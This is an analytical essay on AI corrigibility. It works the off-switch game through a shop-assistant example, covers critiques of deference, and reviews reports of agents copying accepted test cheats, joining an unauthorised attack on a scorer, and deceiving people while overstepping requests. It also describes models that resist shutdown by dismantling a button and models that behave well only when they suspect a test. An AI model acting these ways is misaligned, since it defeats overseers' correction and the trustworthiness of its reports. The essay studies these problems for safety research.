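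The argument depends on the person's judgement. If lightning switched the robot off at random, the interruption would carry no information about the action, and the robot would never do better by waiting for it than by choosing the better of acting and stopping.

Real managers do err, so the assistant has to compare their mistakes with its own. Say a cancellation is worth +10 if the battery doesn't fit and −10 if it does, and leaving the order alone is worth 0. If the assistant gives probability p to the battery not fitting, cancelling at once is worth

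10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1)

If the manager makes the wrong decision with probability e, a good cancellation goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Waiting is therefore worth

10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e)

Waiting is better than cancelling immediately only if the manager's error rate, e, is below 1 − p, where p is the assistant's confidence that cancelling is right. When p is 0.6, the assistant should wait for any manager who errs less than 40 per cent of the time, but when p is 0.95, that threshold falls to 5 per cent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result that an assistant that is certain has no reason to wait for anyone who ever makes a mistake.

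They don't treat this as a defect in every case. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car can determine quite well what it should do, and the toddler would be a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

Higher stakes favour waiting. If a wrong cancellation caused a loss of 100 instead of 10, the error rate the assistant should tolerate at p = 0.95 would rise from 5 to about 34 per cent. People may also be more careful when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who makes fewer mistakes as the potential loss grows. In their model, someone who errs 10 per cent of the time when the loss is 10 errs 25 per cent of the time when it is 5, and about 1 per cent of the time when it is 20. That seems optimistic for rare dangers, which people get little practice in judging. *A Game-Theoretic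 Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops such assumptions and works out what the robot will do for any pattern of beliefs and human error.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a system as unsure as possible, so that it always asks, makes it less useful. Their robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched its evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

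### Obedience that declines as the system learns

The argument for waiting weakens if p rises as the assistant gains experience. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied this with simulated robots in *Should Robots be Obedient?* At each step, a person ordered one of ten actions, and the robot chose whether to obey. The robot used the orders to estimate how much the person cared about each of ten features of an action.

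The robots became less obedient as they learned, until they followed only the orders that were best for the person. They did better for the person than a robot that always obeyed, which can never improve on the person's own decisions. The eventual gain was largest with people who made many mistakes, but it took longer to appear because mistaken orders reveal less about what someone wants.

So a fall in obedience can mean that the system has learned well, or that it has the wrong model of the person. Imagine that the shop's assistant has learned how the manager weighs price and fit but knows nothing about warranties. When the manager refuses to cancel an order because the customer would lose a warranty, the assistant mistakes the refusal for an error, raises its estimate of e, and asks less often. Milli and colleagues found that robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have,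 and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they should have, but still did better than a robot that always obeyed. A designer is therefore safer giving the system too many possible considerations than too few.

Milli and colleagues also proposed a way for a robot to check whether its model is missing something. The robot obeys its first ten orders regardless, and works out for each one whether it would have followed that order if it had received no others. With the estimation method they used, a robot with the right features should nearly always find that it would have obeyed. If it often finds that it would not have, its model is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this check improved the results of robots with missing features and did not worsen the others' results in the long run. They conclude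 that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them err towards obedience.

### When the uncertainty leaves out the mistake

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, disputes the premise that the robot's goal is what is best for the person. In Carey's example, an action is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability. Nine in ten systems have the right goal, but one in ten has a sign error in its code and values the −50 outcome at 54. The faulty system doesn't know which outcome will occur, but it assigns a positive value to both, so an order to shut down gives it no reason to stop.

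The sign error and the harmful outcome coincide in 5 per cent of cases, which lowers the person's average result by 2.5. The remaining cases can add at most 1.9, so the person loses on average whatever they order. The proofs about waiting don't cover this system, because they assume it has the right goal and lacks only some facts about it.

Carey also finds a gap in the ten-order check. Suppose a system's software treats two actions as the same, and the system always performs the worse of the two. When the person orders the better action, the system records a successful prediction. It passes the check with a perfect score, stops obeying, and repeats the worse action indefinitely. If the better action was shutting down, the system would never shut down.

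Eliezer Yudkowsky's problem of fully updated deference starts from the premise that the person's decision is the only further evidence. A capable system can usually find other evidence. Suppose p is 0.6 and the manager errs 10 per cent of the time, so that waiting is worth 5 and cancelling at once is worth 2. The assistant could instead check the shop's old orders to find out whether the battery fits, with an error rate of 5 per cent. Acting on the result is worth 10(0.6 − 0.05) = 5.5. If the records indicate that the battery doesn't fit, p rises to about 97 per cent, and the manager would have to err less than 3 or 4 per cent of the time to be worth asking. If they indicate that it does fit, p falls to about 7 per cent, and asking isn't worthwhile then either.

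The uncertainty that made the assistant defer was therefore temporary. Worse, a system that expects to learn more later has a reason to avoid being switched off now, because shutdown would prevent it from using what it learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede much of this, noting that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, gather the information, and then decide for itself.

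None of this does harm if the system ends up with the right goal. The dispute is over whether anyone can write a learning rule that produces that goal. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) recounts the exchange between Yudkowsky's institute and the Berkeley group of Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper. It illustrates Yudkowsky's side with an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, and which is unsure only about the colour. The AI might wait for an answer about the colour, but no answer would make it reconsider making paperclips.

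### Fixed rules, permanent doubt and useful disobedience

One reply is to make deference a fixed rule instead of leaving the decision to the system. Carey tried this by forcing the system to shut down whenever the person ordered it. The person could then order a safe alternative worth 1 and then order a shutdown. Nine in ten systems were sound and took the safe alternative, the faulty tenth had to stop, and the average result rose to 0.9.

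The rule failed again when the faulty system could avoid the situation in which the shutdown order worked. Carey tried giving the system a large reward for shutting down, but then even a sound system shut down and accomplished nothing. A reward equal to what the system would otherwise have earned from then on worked only if avoiding the button slightly reduced its total reward. If dismantling the button brought a small benefit, the faulty system dismantled it. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) calls this kind of compensation indifference, and also describes ignorance, an approach in which the system plans as if nobody will ever shut it down.

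Carey prefers a small shutdown module, with code simple enough to verify, that overrides the rest of the system even if the rest contains serious errors. The system must also have no incentive to remove the module and some small incentive to keep it. The shop can build a modest version by having its order software require the manager's approval for every cancellation, regardless of the assistant's opinion of the manager. But if the assistant can write to customers, it could still persuade them to cancel the orders themselves, so the shop has to restrict every route to the same result.

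Another reply is to keep the system permanently uncertain. If the designer caps p at 0.9, the assistant will always consult a manager who errs 5 per cent of the time. But when the true probability is 0.99, waiting is worth 9.4 and cancelling at once is worth 9.8, so the shop loses a little on every easy case. A more serious problem is that the system's doubt must still respond to evidence. If no evidence could reduce it, the system would have no reason to consult the manager, whose answer is evidence too. The designer needs a system that learns from the manager's current decision but never learns enough from past decisions to predict it, and there is no accepted way to build one.

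Another option is to accept that some discounting is good. Milli and colleagues point out that a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but should not let a child switch it to manual by accident. An assistant that always gave the manager's word full weight would tell customers to charge a battery at the wrong voltage if the manager had mistyped it.

Much of this conflict disappears if the designer separates what the assistant believes from whom it obeys. The assistant can doubt the voltage, say so, and hold back the advice until the manager replies. Reporting the doubt also changes e, because e depends on what the manager knows. A manager who would approve a bad cancellation one time in five from a bare request may do so far less often after seeing the assistant's evidence. For an action that is high-stakes or hard to reverse, it seems better to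 have a fixed rule that requires approval and to let the assistant disagree openly. This loses some value whenever the assistant is right and the manager is wrong, but the rule still works when the assistant is wrong in a way it can't detect.

### Whether real departures show distrust

Justified distrust changes with the evidence, so a system that discounts a reviewer for making mistakes should discount a more accurate reviewer less. Few reports of misbehaving models compare how the model treats more and less accurate reviewers, so other explanations for its behavior usually remain possible.

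*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports the most informative experiments. Agents received programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions forbade them to write code aimed at particular test inputs and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6-Luna, which cheated 7 per cent of the time when it worked alone. Some agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat shown as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

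Rejecting cheats gave limited protection against further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves. Distrust of the reviewer probably doesn't explain this, because other results show that agents responded to verdicts. Agents who saw identical code were far more likely to copy it when the record marked it accepted than when the record marked it rejected or left it unmarked. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent.

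Vaid offers two better explanations. First, agents may take acceptance as permission. One sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat, while 4 of 68 team agents cheated when they had neither that sentence nor any entries in the record. Second, a teammate's cheat shows agents a working method for passing a test that honest code can't pass. Showing lone agents a cheat with no author or verdict attached raised cheating from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. The method would still be useful after a reviewer had rejected it, which may be why rejection did so little to reduce cheating.

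If the permission explanation is right, the agents ranked their sources wrongly. They read the record through a tool, the lowest-ranked source, yet let a verdict in it override a rule in their instructions. Their trained parameters did not change, so retraining had not eroded the trust they assign to a source. Much of the effect also stayed within the conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70 per cent of agents cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39 per cent.

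Adding a note that the test was faulty reduced copying from 86 to 44 per cent in GPT-4.1 and from 95 to 81 per cent in GPT-5.6-Luna. This counts against another possible explanation, that the agents saw no point in the rule protecting the test because they judged the test to be wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 distrusted the test with good reason but still obeyed the rule. When shown a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and gave the test's expected answer no weight as evidence of the correct answer.

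These experiments did not test distrust directly, which would require varying how often the reviewer had been right. All of the tasks were programming problems with one bad test, so the rates may not apply to a shop assistant.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents joined an unauthorised attack mainly to learn how an automatic scorer worked, even though they had identified the attack as outside their tasks. This suggests that they were pursuing a score more than doubting the people who set the limits.

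The public evidence on GPT-6.1 Astra is too limited for a diagnosis. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it would not release the model. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the original request without checking back for directions.

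In the off-switch game, a model that fails to check back is choosing to act at once. It could do so because it is too confident about what the user wants (a high p), because it rates the user's judgement as poor (a high e), or because its training rewarded finished tasks and never rewarded questions. A developer could distinguish these causes by changing one thing at a time. If the model asks more often when the request is ambiguous, it is responding to its own uncertainty. If it asks a novice less often than an expert about the same request, it is giving less weight to the novice's judgement. If neither change affects how often it asks, it probably has a habit of carrying on, which better information about the user won't fix. The deception needs a separate explanation, because a model that was merely overconfident would have little reason to hide what it had done.

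### A channel for true statements only

Developers can also give a model good reason to distrust them. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* points out that people routinely lie to AI systems in tests, and that developers control much of what a system sees and believes. A system might therefore reasonably doubt a sincere offer from its developer. Forethought credits the researcher Lukas Finnveden with proposing that companies publish a policy on when they intend to be honest with their models.

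Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* describes a policy in which a company chooses a string of text and commits to being honest whenever it presents a model with that string, except in pretraining. The company also promises never to deceive models about which string is the real one. It announces the policy publicly so that later models learn about it from their training data. By default, it removes the string from what customers send, and it allows the string only in messages it has checked for honesty.

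One reader of *Being honest with AIs* objected that a single person could ruin the string by lying with it, and that millions would be tempted to. Filtering addresses this for models that run on a company's own servers, but not for models that anyone can download and run without the filter. A special token would be harder to forge than ordinary text, though models might respond to imitations of it, as they do to imitations of role markers.

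Announcing the policy may not make a model rely on it, because a label's influence in training seems to depend mainly on how often the statements carrying it are true. Training probably needs to include many examples of true statements with the label. A model can't check most of what its developer says, so audits of the labeled statements by an outside body would give the model, and everyone else, better grounds for trust.

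Overusing the string would create a different problem, because it makes tagged statements more credible partly by making untagged ones less credible. Suppose a developer tells a model 100 times that it is dealing with a real customer, and this is true 50 times. With no other clue, the model should give each statement a 50 per cent chance of being true. If the developer adds the string to 40 of the true statements, only 10 of the other 60 are true, so the model's trust in an untagged statement should drop to 17 per cent.

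This matters most for a model that already suspects it is being tested. It may behave well only because of that suspicion, or it may do something harmful because it assumes nothing is real. Tagging every real conversation with the string would stop the model from mistaking real conversations for tests, but it could then recognize tests by the missing string and behave well only in them. Developers would do better to reserve the string for situations that tests don't need to imitate, such as offering a model a deal. For ordinary testing, *Being honest with AIs* suggests telling models that some of what they have seen on certain topics is false, without specifying which parts. This keeps the model uncertain, which gives the developer most of the benefit of lying to it.

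The string should affect only what the model believes. A tagged message can establish that a customer is real, but the model should follow the shop's rule against discounts whether or not it believes that. If the model obeys the rule in apparent tests but breaks it in conversations that contain the string, its ranking depends on whether it thinks it is being tested.

A developer can test whether the string works by choosing a true fact that the model is likely to find surprising, such as an event after its training ended, and comparing α for that statement with and without the string. False statements would better test how far the model trusts the string, but each one would break the promise that the string depends on.
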